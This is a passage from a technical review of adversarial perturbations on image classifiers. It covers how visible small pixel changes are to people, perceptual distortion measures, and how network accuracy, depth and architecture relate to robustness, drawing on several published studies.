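The two experiments used different pictures and different attacks. Redgrave and Czajka also repeated their photographs and altered a larger share of them, which may have made people more willing to answer "perturbed". Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show which mattered most.

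### Why a change shows in the sky but not in foliage

People see a change more easily when the area around it is smooth. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by only 1 or 2 grey levels, so a pattern of ±8 is the strongest texture there. In foliage, neighbouring pixels often differ by tens of grey levels, and this variation hides the same pattern, an effect vision scientists call masking.

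Göpfert and colleagues used masking to hide an attack. Around each pixel they computed the entropy of the grey values:

S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of nearby pixels in each range of grey values. Entropy is low in a uniform area and high in one with many different values. Their second attack followed the same steps as the basic iterative method but changed only pixels with high local entropy.

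People called these pairs identical more than half the time, and far more often than pairs from the basic attack. But they answered "Identical" significantly less often than for pairs that really were identical, so they must have noticed some of the changes. The paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the hidden changes therefore goes too far.

Hiding a perturbation in part of a picture can require larger changes there. In a separate demonstration, Göpfert and colleagues varied the strength of the attack across a picture. The network reached 99% confidence in the wrong class after 14 steps when the average strength was 43% of the full attack, and after 86 steps when it was 4%. A well-hidden perturbation can therefore have a larger ε than an easily visible one.

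How visible a perturbation is also depends on the spacing of its pattern. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of the visual field, and much less sensitive to very fine ones. On a typical desktop monitor at a distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 40 pixels. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about 20 times per degree, which is hard to see. Enlarging the picture fourfold reduces this to five times per degree, close to the range where vision is most sensitive.

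This makes it risky to apply these results to small images. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture is less than a centimetre wide on such a monitor, so people normally enlarge it, and the perturbation with it. None of the five experiments used pictures that small. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8 may therefore be more or less visible than the same ε on a full-size photograph.

A standard screen shows only whole grey levels, which is why Shah and colleagues tested nothing below ε = 1. On a mid-grey background, a pattern of ±1 grey level produces a brightness contrast of about 2%, and one of ±8 about 14%. In good conditions people can detect contrasts below 1%, so in principle they could see a perturbation of 1 or 2 grey levels. They usually miss it because it is fine-grained and the picture masks it.

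Some attacks are easier to see than others, even on the same screen and at the same ε. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16. They told the participants that exactly half were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. If all the attacks had been equally visible, people would have picked about half of each attack's pictures.

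| Attack | Pictures picked | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 grey levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 grey levels |
| M-Attack | about 30% | 8 grey levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 30% | 10 grey levels |

The average pixel changes come from the paper's main tests. They help explain why people picked fewer pictures from the two M-Attack versions, which use less of the budget. But AnyAttack was much easier to spot than SSA-CWA, even though SSA-CWA changed the pixels slightly more, so the pattern of the changes must also matter.

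### Comparing ε with ℓ2, SSIM and LPIPS

The ℓ2 size reflects the total amount of change better than ε does, but it doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are. A perturbation is much easier to see in the sky than on leaves, even if its ε and ℓ2 size are the same in both places.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures one small window at a time. If μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values in a window before and after the change, σ² and σ′² the variances, and c the covariance between the two versions, then

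SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. C₂ is usually about 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1, and lower scores mean less similarity. The score for a whole picture is the average of its windows' scores.

To see how SSIM reflects masking, suppose that a perturbation raises half of the values in a window by 8 grey levels and lowers the other half by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The mean stays the same, the variance grows by 64, and the covariance equals the original variance. The score is then

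SSIM = (2σ² + 58.5) / (2σ² + 64 + 58.5)

For perturbations with the same ε and ℓ2 size, the score is 0.51 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and 0.98 in foliage with a standard deviation of 40.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes two pictures through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the internal features the network produces for each. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an adversarial perturbation may shift its score more than the visible change would justify.

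In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) give both measures for a large set of attacked pictures they built to test detectors of AI-generated images. The ± figures are standard deviations across pictures. The last column is the largest possible ℓ2 size for their 256×256 pictures, on the 0–1 scale.

| ε | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest possible ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 13.9 |
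| 16 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 27.8 |
| 32 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 55.6 |

At ε = 8 the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as the mean, so perturbations with the same ε distort some pictures far more than others. These figures come from ten steps of PGD, and another attack might produce less distortion at the same ε.

Eddoubi and colleagues warn that SSIM and LPIPS measure distortion, not visibility. They do not call their perturbations imperceptible, even at ε = 8. Without ratings from viewers, nobody can convert an LPIPS score of 0.09 into the probability that someone will notice the perturbation. Both measures are more useful for comparing attacks on the same images than for deciding whether a perturbation is visible.

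### Seeing a change and misjudging the picture

The experiments described so far tested only whether people noticed a change, but someone can notice grain in a photograph of a dog and still have no doubt that it shows a dog. Other experiments tested whether a perturbation affects what people think the picture shows.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations of up to 32 grey levels, designed to fool several networks at once, led people to choose the wrong class more often. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it weakened the effect, so the errors were not simply due to noise. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a perturbation large enough to notice on a screen, and the short viewing time left people little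 chance to correct a first impression.

Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People chose the version the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

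The result suggests that a perturbation can influence people slightly at sizes where they would rarely report seeing it. It does not mean that people mistook the picture for a cat, because a forced choice over many trials can reveal a very weak preference. A classifier under attack, by contrast, may output the wrong class with near certainty.

### A visible range, not a single threshold

Together, the experiments give a range for each ε. The figures for side-by-side viewing include the corrections for rating and guessing.

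| ε | Noticed with the original alongside | Noticed without the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | At most about 14%, probably mostly false alarms | Seldom |
| 4 | 3% to 39% | Most bird photographs |
| 8 | 41% to 66% | 27% to more than 80% |
| 16 | 77% to 88% | 42% |

The best-supported estimate is therefore that people notice the perturbation at a size of about 4 to 16 grey levels. This applies to full-size photographs on ordinary screens, attacks that spread their changes over most of the picture, and people who know to look for changes. People without that warning would probably notice less.

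The perturbation becomes visible towards the lower end of the range, or below it, when the background is smooth or the picture is enlarged, and towards the upper end when the texture is busy. When an attack concentrates its changes in a small or complex part of the picture, ε can go far above 16 before people notice.

The usual ImageNet budget of ε = 4 is at the bottom of this range, and the ε = 16 limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose is at the top. Networks with standard training can fail well below this range. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, a ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of unaltered bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack at ε = 1.

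## Eighteen ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers compared

In 2018 Su and colleagues compared 18 ordinarily trained ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. Within several architecture families, however, fooling the deeper networks took slightly larger perturbations. The networks came from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. The only NASNet network was made of building blocks found by an automated search.

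Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They ran an untargeted attack and two targeted ones, one towards a random class and one towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They also tested each network's perturbations on the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs.

### Why success rates stop distinguishing networks

FGSM attacks targeting a random class succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting, and a larger ε lowered their success rate. I-FGSM had a high success rate on all 18 networks with only 10 steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a success rate close to 100% on almost all of them.

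Rates this high are little help in judging which network is more robust. If ε exceeds the minimum distortion for nearly every correctly classified image, both networks will have rates close to 100%, even if fooling one typically takes a change of 3 grey levels and fooling the other takes 10.

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran into this problem. They ran 16 untargeted attacks against four networks, using 1,000 images that all four classified correctly. These are the success rates of three of the attacks at ε = 8:

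| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 97.7% | 92.4% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative, 10 steps | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Jung and colleagues concluded that lightweight networks are easier to fool and that Inception v3's complexity appears to protect it. They relied on averages over all 16 attacks, which were 99.1% for MobileNet and 89.3% for Inception v3. Much of that gap comes from the three one-step attacks. Without them, the averages are 99.5% and 95.4%.

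A low success rate can be just as misleading. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the parameter κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit. With κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50, although that network was one of the easiest to fool as measured by distortion. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in the range of networks' logits, which make the same margin harder to reach on some networks than on others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* similarly argues that one attack configuration is not enough to show that one defence is more robust than another.

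### The search for the smallest successful ε

Su and colleagues therefore compared minimum distortions, which they found by binary search. Their released code, *Adversarial Survey*, attacks an image at a starting ε, then halves ε after a success or doubles it after a failure. Once both outcomes have occurred, it tries the midpoint between the latest success and the latest failure. If an image's true minimum were 0.012, a search starting at 0.02 would succeed there, fail at 0.01, succeed at 0.015 and 0.0125, fail at 0.01125, and so on.

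The code stores pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of 1, so multiplying a distortion by 255 converts it to grey levels. In this example, the sample command's nine attempts would locate the minimum to within about 0.02 grey levels. By default, the script makes only five attempts, starting at 0.01, which can leave an uncertainty of more than 1 grey level on the more robust networks. The sample command uses 50 steps per attempt, and the default is 10.

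Two features of the attack may make the distortions larger than necessary. First, with T steps of size ε/T, a pixel value can reach the edge of its allowed range only if it moves in the same direction at every step. Kurakin and colleagues had allowed a few extra steps. Second, the code by default follows the gradient of the target's logit alone. This avoids the rounding problems of cross-entropy but ignores the true class's logit, which the target's logit must exceed. A stronger attack would probably find smaller distortions, and the reduction could differ between networks.

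### Higher accuracy, smaller perturbations

For targeted I-FGSM with random targets, Su and colleagues fitted this line:

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 ln(error) + 6.2] / 100

Here, error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. AlexNet's accuracy is 56.9%, so its error is 0.431, and the logarithm of that error is −0.84. The formula gives (−2.44 + 6.2)/100, or about 0.038, which is 9.6 grey levels.

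The line was fitted to only six of the 18 networks, those on the accuracy–robustness frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network tested is both more accurate and harder to fool. The paper shows measured distortions only in plots, so the last column below gives values from the fitted line.

| Network | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Input side (pixels) | Fitted distortion (grey levels) |
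|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 60 | 227 | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 144 | 224 | 6.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 138 | 224 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 60.6 | 299 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 56.1 | 299 | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 88.9 | 331 | 2.8 |

AlexNet's figure is within the range where people start to notice a perturbation, and NASNet's is below it. On this line, halving the error lowers the distortion by 0.020, or about 5 grey levels.

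Su and colleagues call this relation a linear scaling law, but it can't hold for much more accurate networks. The line reaches zero at an error of 11.8%, which implies that a network with 88.2% accuracy would misclassify images without any perturbation. Later ImageNet networks have passed that accuracy. The line is better read as a summary of six networks from 2012 to 2017.

The choice of images could have produced part of the trend. AlexNet classifies only about 57% of images correctly, and these are probably easier on average than the 83% that NASNet gets right, so attacks on AlexNet start from easier images. To check, Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend remained. It also held with least-likely targets, for which AlexNet was again the hardest to fool and NASNet the easiest. The paper prints the same ℓ∞ formula for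 both tests, [4.3 ln(error) + 8.5]/100, which may be a copying error, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

The ℓ2 distortion found by the Carlini–Wagner attack showed the same overall trend, as did CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion without running an attack. On the fitted lines, AlexNet's value is about 3.4 times NASNet's for ℓ∞ distortion, 7 times for ℓ2 distortion and 2 times for CLEVER. The ℓ2 ratio is very rough because the published coefficients are rounded.

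The ℓ2 comparison also favours networks with small inputs. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels to make different input sizes comparable, but the ℓ2 size of a uniform change grows only with the square root of that number. For the same change per value, a network with 299-pixel inputs therefore scores 25% lower than one with 224-pixel inputs, and NASNet, with 331-pixel inputs, scores 32% lower. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio between AlexNet's and NASNet's scores from about 7 to about 5, so the trend would remain. Jung and colleagues used the appropriate scaling when they raised their ℓ2 budget from 560 to 750 for Inception v3's larger inputs.

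### Deeper networks within a family

Su and colleagues found that within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, fooling deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations. They did not report the same pattern for ℓ2.

This seems to conflict with the fitted line, because the deeper ResNets are also more accurate. Accuracy rises from 75.6% for ResNet-50 to 77.8% for ResNet-152, which on the line corresponds to a fall in distortion from 5.4 to 4.7 grey levels, but the measured distortion rose slightly.

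These results are consistent because the line describes only the frontier. ResNet-152 is on the frontier, but ResNet-50 is not, because ResNet-152 is both more accurate and harder to fool. Adding layers moved the ResNets closer to the frontier, while moving along it means switching to a different design. The line therefore doesn't predict the effect of making a particular network deeper.

The ResNets provide the best-controlled depth comparison in the study because all three use 299-pixel inputs and the same kind of block. But ResNet-152 has 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so the improvement could come from size as well as depth.

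The other two families are harder to interpret. Of the three DenseNets, the 121- and 169-layer versions add 32 channels per layer and the 161-layer version adds 48, so only the first two differ in depth without also differing in this width setting. The Inception networks changed their modules from version to version, and the input size rose from 224 to 299 pixels between v2 and v3. Su and colleagues list 48 layers for both v2 and v3, so by their count a difference between the two can't be due to depth.

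### Does family matter more than size?

Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does, because attacks needed similar distortions to fool networks of different sizes within the same family. As an example, they compared AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters and was the hardest to fool, with MobileNet-0.50, which has about 1.4 million and was much easier to fool.

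This pair doesn't support the conclusion. The two networks have similar accuracy, 56.9% and 59.1%, but AlexNet is more than 40 times as large, so its robustness could come from its size, its design or both. AlexNet and ResNet-152 make a better pair because both have about 60 million parameters. Their fitted distortions are 9.6 and 4.7 grey levels, but their accuracies differ by 21 percentage points.

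The six networks on the frontier are the six largest in the study, which suggests that size matters. Each has at least 56 million parameters, and none of the other 12 has more than 45 million. At similar accuracy, the largest networks were the hardest to fool. For example, VGG-16 is on the frontier with 71.5% accuracy, while MobileNet-1.0, which has 4.3 million parameters, falls below the frontier with 70.9% accuracy. Parameter count is a crude measure of size, though, since most of the parameters in AlexNet and VGG are in the last few layers.

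Input size may also explain the differences between families. Along the frontier, it rises almost in step with accuracy, from 227 pixels per side for AlexNet to 331 for NASNet, and a larger input gives the attacker more values to change.

Training may also differ between families. Zhang's *setup_imagenet.py*, a companion program by one of the study's two lead authors, loads the same 18 networks and prepares images in four ways, one each for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, and a fourth for the other 12 networks. These differences don't affect the measured distortions, but they suggest that the networks came from different training pipelines. Networks in one family may therefore have similar distortions partly because their developers trained them the same way.

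The three MobileNets share the same layout and differ in width and intended input size, but the paper lists their input sizes as layer counts. MobileNet-1.0 therefore appears to have 224 layers, more than any other network in the study. A plot of distortion against the listed counts would show some of the apparently deepest networks among the easiest to fool. The released code also sets all three to 224-pixel inputs, although the names of two specify 128 and 160, so the accuracies in the paper may not match the networks as tested.

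A fairer test would compare networks from different families with similar accuracy, size and input resolution. Inception-v1 (69.8% accuracy, 6.7 million parameters) and MobileNet-1.0 (70.9%, 4.3 million) nearly meet these criteria. DenseNet-121 and Inception-v2 are another suitable pair. The paper plots these networks but gives no numerical distortion values for them. Its results show large differences between families but don't establish that architecture alone causes them.

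### Depth in later comparisons

Other researchers have since looked for a depth effect with different attacks. *Depth, Breadth, and Complexity* (Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2022) used PGD on 12 networks from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. Largely the same group published two follow-ups in 2024. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues) used white-box attacks, and *From Attack to Defense* used black-box attacks. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (Cheng and Hu, 2020) changed randomly chosen pixels instead of using gradients.

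| Study | Attack | ε (grey levels) | Steps | Deeper networks in a family harder to fool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Targeted I-FGSM | Smallest that succeeds | 10 by default, 50 in the sample command | Slightly, in ResNet, DenseNet and Inception |
| Cheng and Hu | Random pixel changes | No limit per pixel | None | Mostly, in ResNet |
| Jung and colleagues | Basic iterative; PGD | 8 | 10; 50 | Not tested |
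| Juraev and colleagues, 2022 | PGD | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, in ResNet, VGG and DenseNet |
| Juraev and colleagues, 2024, white-box | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner | About 2.6 for PGD | Not stated | Yes, in VGG |
| Juraev and colleagues, 2024, black-box | SimBA, HopSkipJump, Boundary, MGAAttack | 12 for MGAAttack | Up to 6,000; 20; 1,000; 1,000 queries | Yes on ImageNet, no on CIFAR-100 |

The VGG results come closest to separating the effect of depth from that of size. From VGG-11 to VGG-19, the parameter count rises only 8%, from 133 to 144 million. In the white-box tests, Juraev and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of layers grew. Attacks also took longer on the deeper networks. The researchers count this as further evidence of robustness, but attack time is a poor measure of it because each gradient takes longer to compute in a deeper network.

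The same paper compared VGG networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to stabilise training. Batch normalisation raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points under FGSM, 1.8 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.6 under PGD. As in the tests by Jung and colleagues, the difference was largest under FGSM, the one-step attack, so a comparison using FGSM alone would have overstated the effect.

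Juraev and colleagues report average attack success rates of 73% for Inception V3, 49% for Inception V4 and 40% for Inception-ResNet V2. By their count, depth does not explain the drop from V3 to V4, because V3 has 48 layers and V4 has 49. Su and colleagues count 76 layers in V4, and the two papers also disagree about Inception-ResNet V2, with 164 layers in one and 96 in the other. The versions differ in many ways, so a design change could easily explain the result.

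The MobileNet results have the same weakness. The attacks' average success rate was 97.6% on MobileNet V2, 92.3% on the small version of V3 and 91.1% on the large one. Most of the drop came between V2 and the small V3, which has a different activation function and additional modules that reweight the channels. The two V3 networks have 65 and 157 layers by the paper's count, but their success rates differ by only about 1 point.

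Gradient masking could also lower the success rate on a deeper network, but it wouldn't directly affect HopSkipJump or the Boundary attack, which use only the network's predicted labels. Juraev and colleagues ran both of these black-box attacks and measured the perturbation as 1 − SSIM, which they call the noise rate. On ImageNet, the noise rate rose with the number of layers in all three families. For one photograph of an airship, HopSkipJump needed a noise rate of 8.4% on ResNet-18, 16.3% on ResNet-50 and 28.6% on ResNet-152. Gradient masking therefore can't be the whole explanation, although an attack with a fixed number of iterations may stop further from the smallest successful perturbation on some networks than on others.

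For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Juraev and colleagues trained every network themselves with the same settings, which removes most of the differences in training. They report that deeper networks still tended to be more robust on CIFAR-10, although ResNet-152 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-18 (94.6% against 94.8%). If so, a depth effect does not require higher accuracy. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. They suggest the networks' lower accuracy there may be the reason, but did not test this.

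Cheng and Hu studied a different kind of robustness by inverting up to 200 randomly chosen pixels in MNIST digits, sometimes turning a black pixel fully white. They trained each convolutional network until it reached about 99% accuracy, so differences in accuracy were small. With three of their four kinds of noise, ResNets with 50 or more layers did better than those with 18 or 34. With the fourth, which altered pixels at the edges of the digits, robustness improved with each increase in depth.

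However, the shallower VGG-19 did better than ResNet-50 at the heaviest level of all four kinds of noise. After 200 changes from white to black, VGG-19 still classified 75% of the digits correctly and ResNet-50 only 45%. Even a network with a single hidden layer did better than ResNet-50 on the edge noise, 61% to 40%. These results don't transfer directly to adversarial attacks, which are far more effective than random changes.

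Comparisons between families can even reverse from one study to another. By the line that Su and colleagues fitted, VGG-19 needs a larger perturbation than ResNet-152. The black-box tests by Juraev and colleagues gave the opposite order:

| Network | Layers | Noise rate under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 19 | 0.024 ± 0.036 |
| MobileNet V2 | 53 | 0.028 ± 0.038 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 0.055 ± 0.061 |
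| GoogLeNet | 22 | 0.081 ± 0.088 |

The spreads are larger than the averages, but the averages are fairly precise because each covers 1,000 images. If the ± figures are standard deviations across images, the gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-152 is about 14 times its standard error. GoogLeNet has about one-seventh as many layers as ResNet-152 but needed more noise, so depth does not predict the order across families either.

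Several differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. Su and colleagues used targeted attacks, measured the largest change to any pixel value and gave the ResNets larger images than the VGGs. Juraev and colleagues measured structural similarity, used ImageNet images of one size and took their networks from a different software library. The depth effect within families is small but appears under several kinds of attack, whereas the ranking of families depends on the measure used.

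## Changing depth alone: theory and controlled experiments

Ready-made networks of different depths usually also differ in size, training or input resolution. Theory can hold these factors fixed, and a few experiments have tried to. The theory starts from how much each layer can amplify a small change in its input.

### The Lipschitz product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

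‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small input perturbations. For a layer that only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, K is the most by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has K = 1.

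When layers run one after another, the product of their constants is an upper bound for the whole network:

K ≤ K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

If each layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 1.1, the upper bound on the total stretch is a factor of 2.6 for ten layers and 117 for fifty. If each layer's maximum factor is 0.9, fifty layers shrink every change to at most about 0.5% of its original size. Extra layers therefore raise the bound only if their maximum factors exceed 1.

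Real networks amplify changes far less than the bound allows, because reaching it would require every layer to stretch the same change as much as possible. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. The bound is 2 × 2 = 4, yet every change comes out of the two layers at its original size. ReLU reduces the actual amplification further, since it removes small changes to clearly negative inputs. The bound also covers all possible inputs, while an attacker has to start from a particular image.

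In a trained network, batch normalisation divides each channel by a fixed standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, so it multiplies any change in that channel by |γ|/σ. Doubling the weights in the layer before it also doubles σ, which cancels the effect. Large weights therefore don't necessarily mean a large Lipschitz constant, and a channel with a small σ can amplify changes even if its weights are small.

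A skip connection turns a block F(x) into x + F(x). If F has constant k, the bound for the block becomes 1 + k. This can make the overall bound larger. Ten blocks with k = 1.1 have a bound of 2.6 without skip connections and about 1,670 with them. In practice, F often learns only a small correction. With k = 0.02, fifty blocks with skip connections have a bound of 2.7.

### Why a larger gradient need not mean a smaller distortion

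Even an exact Lipschitz constant would not show how close an image is to being misclassified, because the first-order estimate of minimum distortion also depends on the logit gap, and extra layers can enlarge both the gap and the gradient. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to measuring a classifier's robustness by its Lipschitz constant, because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the predictions.

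Training favors a wider gap between the true class's logit and the others, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap widens. A layer that amplifies the differences between classes will often amplify perturbations too, but it makes the network easier to fool only if it amplifies the perturbations more than the differences.

Von Berg and colleagues studied the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with network width, while traditional norm-based measures were largely uninformative. They varied width, not depth, but the result shows why a bound on the gradient is not enough to determine whether a larger network is more fragile.

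### The effect of weight scale at initialisation

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and theory can predict how such a network treats a small change. Take a fully connected ReLU layer with m inputs and m outputs, whose weights have mean zero and variance s². A change of length δ in the inputs alters each output by a random amount with variance s²δ². Across m outputs, the squared length of the change is about ms²δ², and ReLU lets through about half of that. On average, the layer therefore multiplies the length of the change by

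√(ms²/2)

| Weight variance s² | Factor per layer | Factor over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m (LeCun initialisation) | 0.71 | 0.00000003 |
| 2/m (He initialisation) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.42/m | 1.1 | 117 |

A weight variance only 21% above that of He initialization produces the factor of 1.1 in the earlier example. Much of the apparent disagreement between theories of depth comes from different assumptions about this variance.

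Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, analysed the case in which the factor is 1. Their theorem assumes that:

- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, whatever the weights
- the units form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice
- the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit
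- weights in different layers are independent, and weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated
- every pixel value reaches the output through the same mix of path types, which is nearly true of convolutional networks.

Under these assumptions, the typical Euclidean length of a logit's gradient doesn't depend on depth or on the number of pixel values d, so the typical gradient entry shrinks as 1/√d. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the logit is proportional to the sum of the magnitudes of all d entries, which grows as d × 1/√d = √d. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one, so at initialisation the same ε moves a logit about seven times as far.

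This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument that a perturbation's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. They hold the average weight fixed, but standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs increases.

The theorem doesn't cover networks with skip connections, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Average pooling also violates the assumption about weights, and it reduces the gradient. Training breaks the assumptions because it makes the weights depend on each other and on the data.

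Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, compared different weight scales directly. They studied fully connected ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, in which training barely moves the weights. Their measure is the average change in the output, to first order, when a random perturbation moves the input to a point within an ℓ2 distance ε. For L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, their upper bound under He initialisation, divided by ε and up to a constant, is

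√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

LeCun initialisation multiplies the whole expression by (√2/2)^(L−2), a factor that becomes 32 times smaller when a network goes from 10 to 20 layers. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that depth helps robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation. Under He and NTK initialisation, they conclude that depth hurts robustness, but only polynomially.

The harm under He initialisation depends on width. With ten layers and CIFAR-10-sized inputs, the bound's first term is about 6.6 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.003 at 10,000. The second term is about 0.06 at both widths and doesn't depend on depth, so for very wide networks the result agrees with that of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. As width grows from a small value, the bound rises, then falls and levels off.

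These results are weak evidence about iterative attacks. An upper bound can rise without the quantity it bounds rising, and the measure averages over random perturbations, which are far weaker than adversarial ones. LeCun initialisation also shrinks a deep network's logits along with their gradients, so a smaller change in output need not mean that the decision boundary is farther away. Outside the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues have results only for two-layer networks, in which greater width helped. Those results don't show how depth affects an ordinary image classifier, whose weights change substantially during training.

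### Exponential growth in random networks, slower growth in trained ones

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) treats a network's layers as time steps in a dynamical system. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states drift apart roughly exponentially. If the same happens to an image and its perturbed version, their distance after l layers is about |δ|e^(λl), where |δ| is the size of the original perturbation and λ is the growth rate per layer.

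To test this, Kent measured a "susceptibility ratio", the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation, using five gradient steps to search for the perturbation that changed the output most. The networks were plain convolutional ones with batch normalisation, no skip connections and the same number of channels in every layer, so depth could vary while width stayed fixed. The inputs were random noise for the random networks and, for the trained ones, food photographs that all the trained networks classified correctly.

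| Layers | Random, 32 channels | Random, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96 | 49 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

Between 4 and 32 layers, the ratio in the random networks grew by about 18% to 21% per layer, depending on the width. Batch normalisation could explain this growth. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, ReLU halves the squared size of a small change but reduces the variance of the signal to 0.34. The next normalisation scales the signal back up to variance 1 and enlarges the change with it, so the change grows by a factor of √(0.5/0.34), or about 1.21, per layer. This rough calculation assumes very wide random networks, but it shows that normalisation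 can amplify small changes while keeping the signal's variance stable.

The ratio grew much more slowly in the trained networks. At 32 channels, it rose about 5.5-fold from 2 to 32 layers, compared with 146-fold in the random networks. Kent describes the trained pattern as closer to logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of depth adds a similar amount. The fit is loose. The four doublings from 2 to 32 layers added 892, 674, 217 and 801, and the doubling to 64 layers reduced the ratio by 1,117. Kent does not explain this drop. A five-step attack may find less effective perturbations in very deep networks, in which case the true ratios there are higher.

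In trained ResNets, the ratio barely grew with depth. It was 781 for ResNet-18, 791 for ResNet-34, 854 for ResNet-50, 893 for ResNet-101 and 847 for ResNet-152. ResNet-152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet-18, but its ratio was only 8% higher.

The ratio measures how far the output moves, but whether the label changes also depends on the distance from the output to the nearest tie between two classes. Kent estimates a safe perturbation size by dividing that distance by the ratio. For example, if the distance is 0.47 and the ratio is 25, the estimate is about 0.019, or 4.8 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A network with twice the ratio and twice the distance would have the same estimate.

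Even so, the ratio was strongly correlated with accuracy under attack (−0.91 at a perturbation size of 0.01). The results for the plain networks are therefore evidence that adding layers can increase vulnerability, at least up to 32 layers. The ResNets all had similar ratios and similar accuracy under attack, so this evidence doesn't apply to them.

### Small networks on simple images

In experiments on shallower networks, by contrast, adding layers improved robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers. It reports that robustness improved clearly with the second layer but only marginally with the third, and that the number of channels made almost no difference. Similarly, *ROBY* (2020) reports that attack success rates fell as the number of layers rose in fully connected networks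 with equally wide layers.

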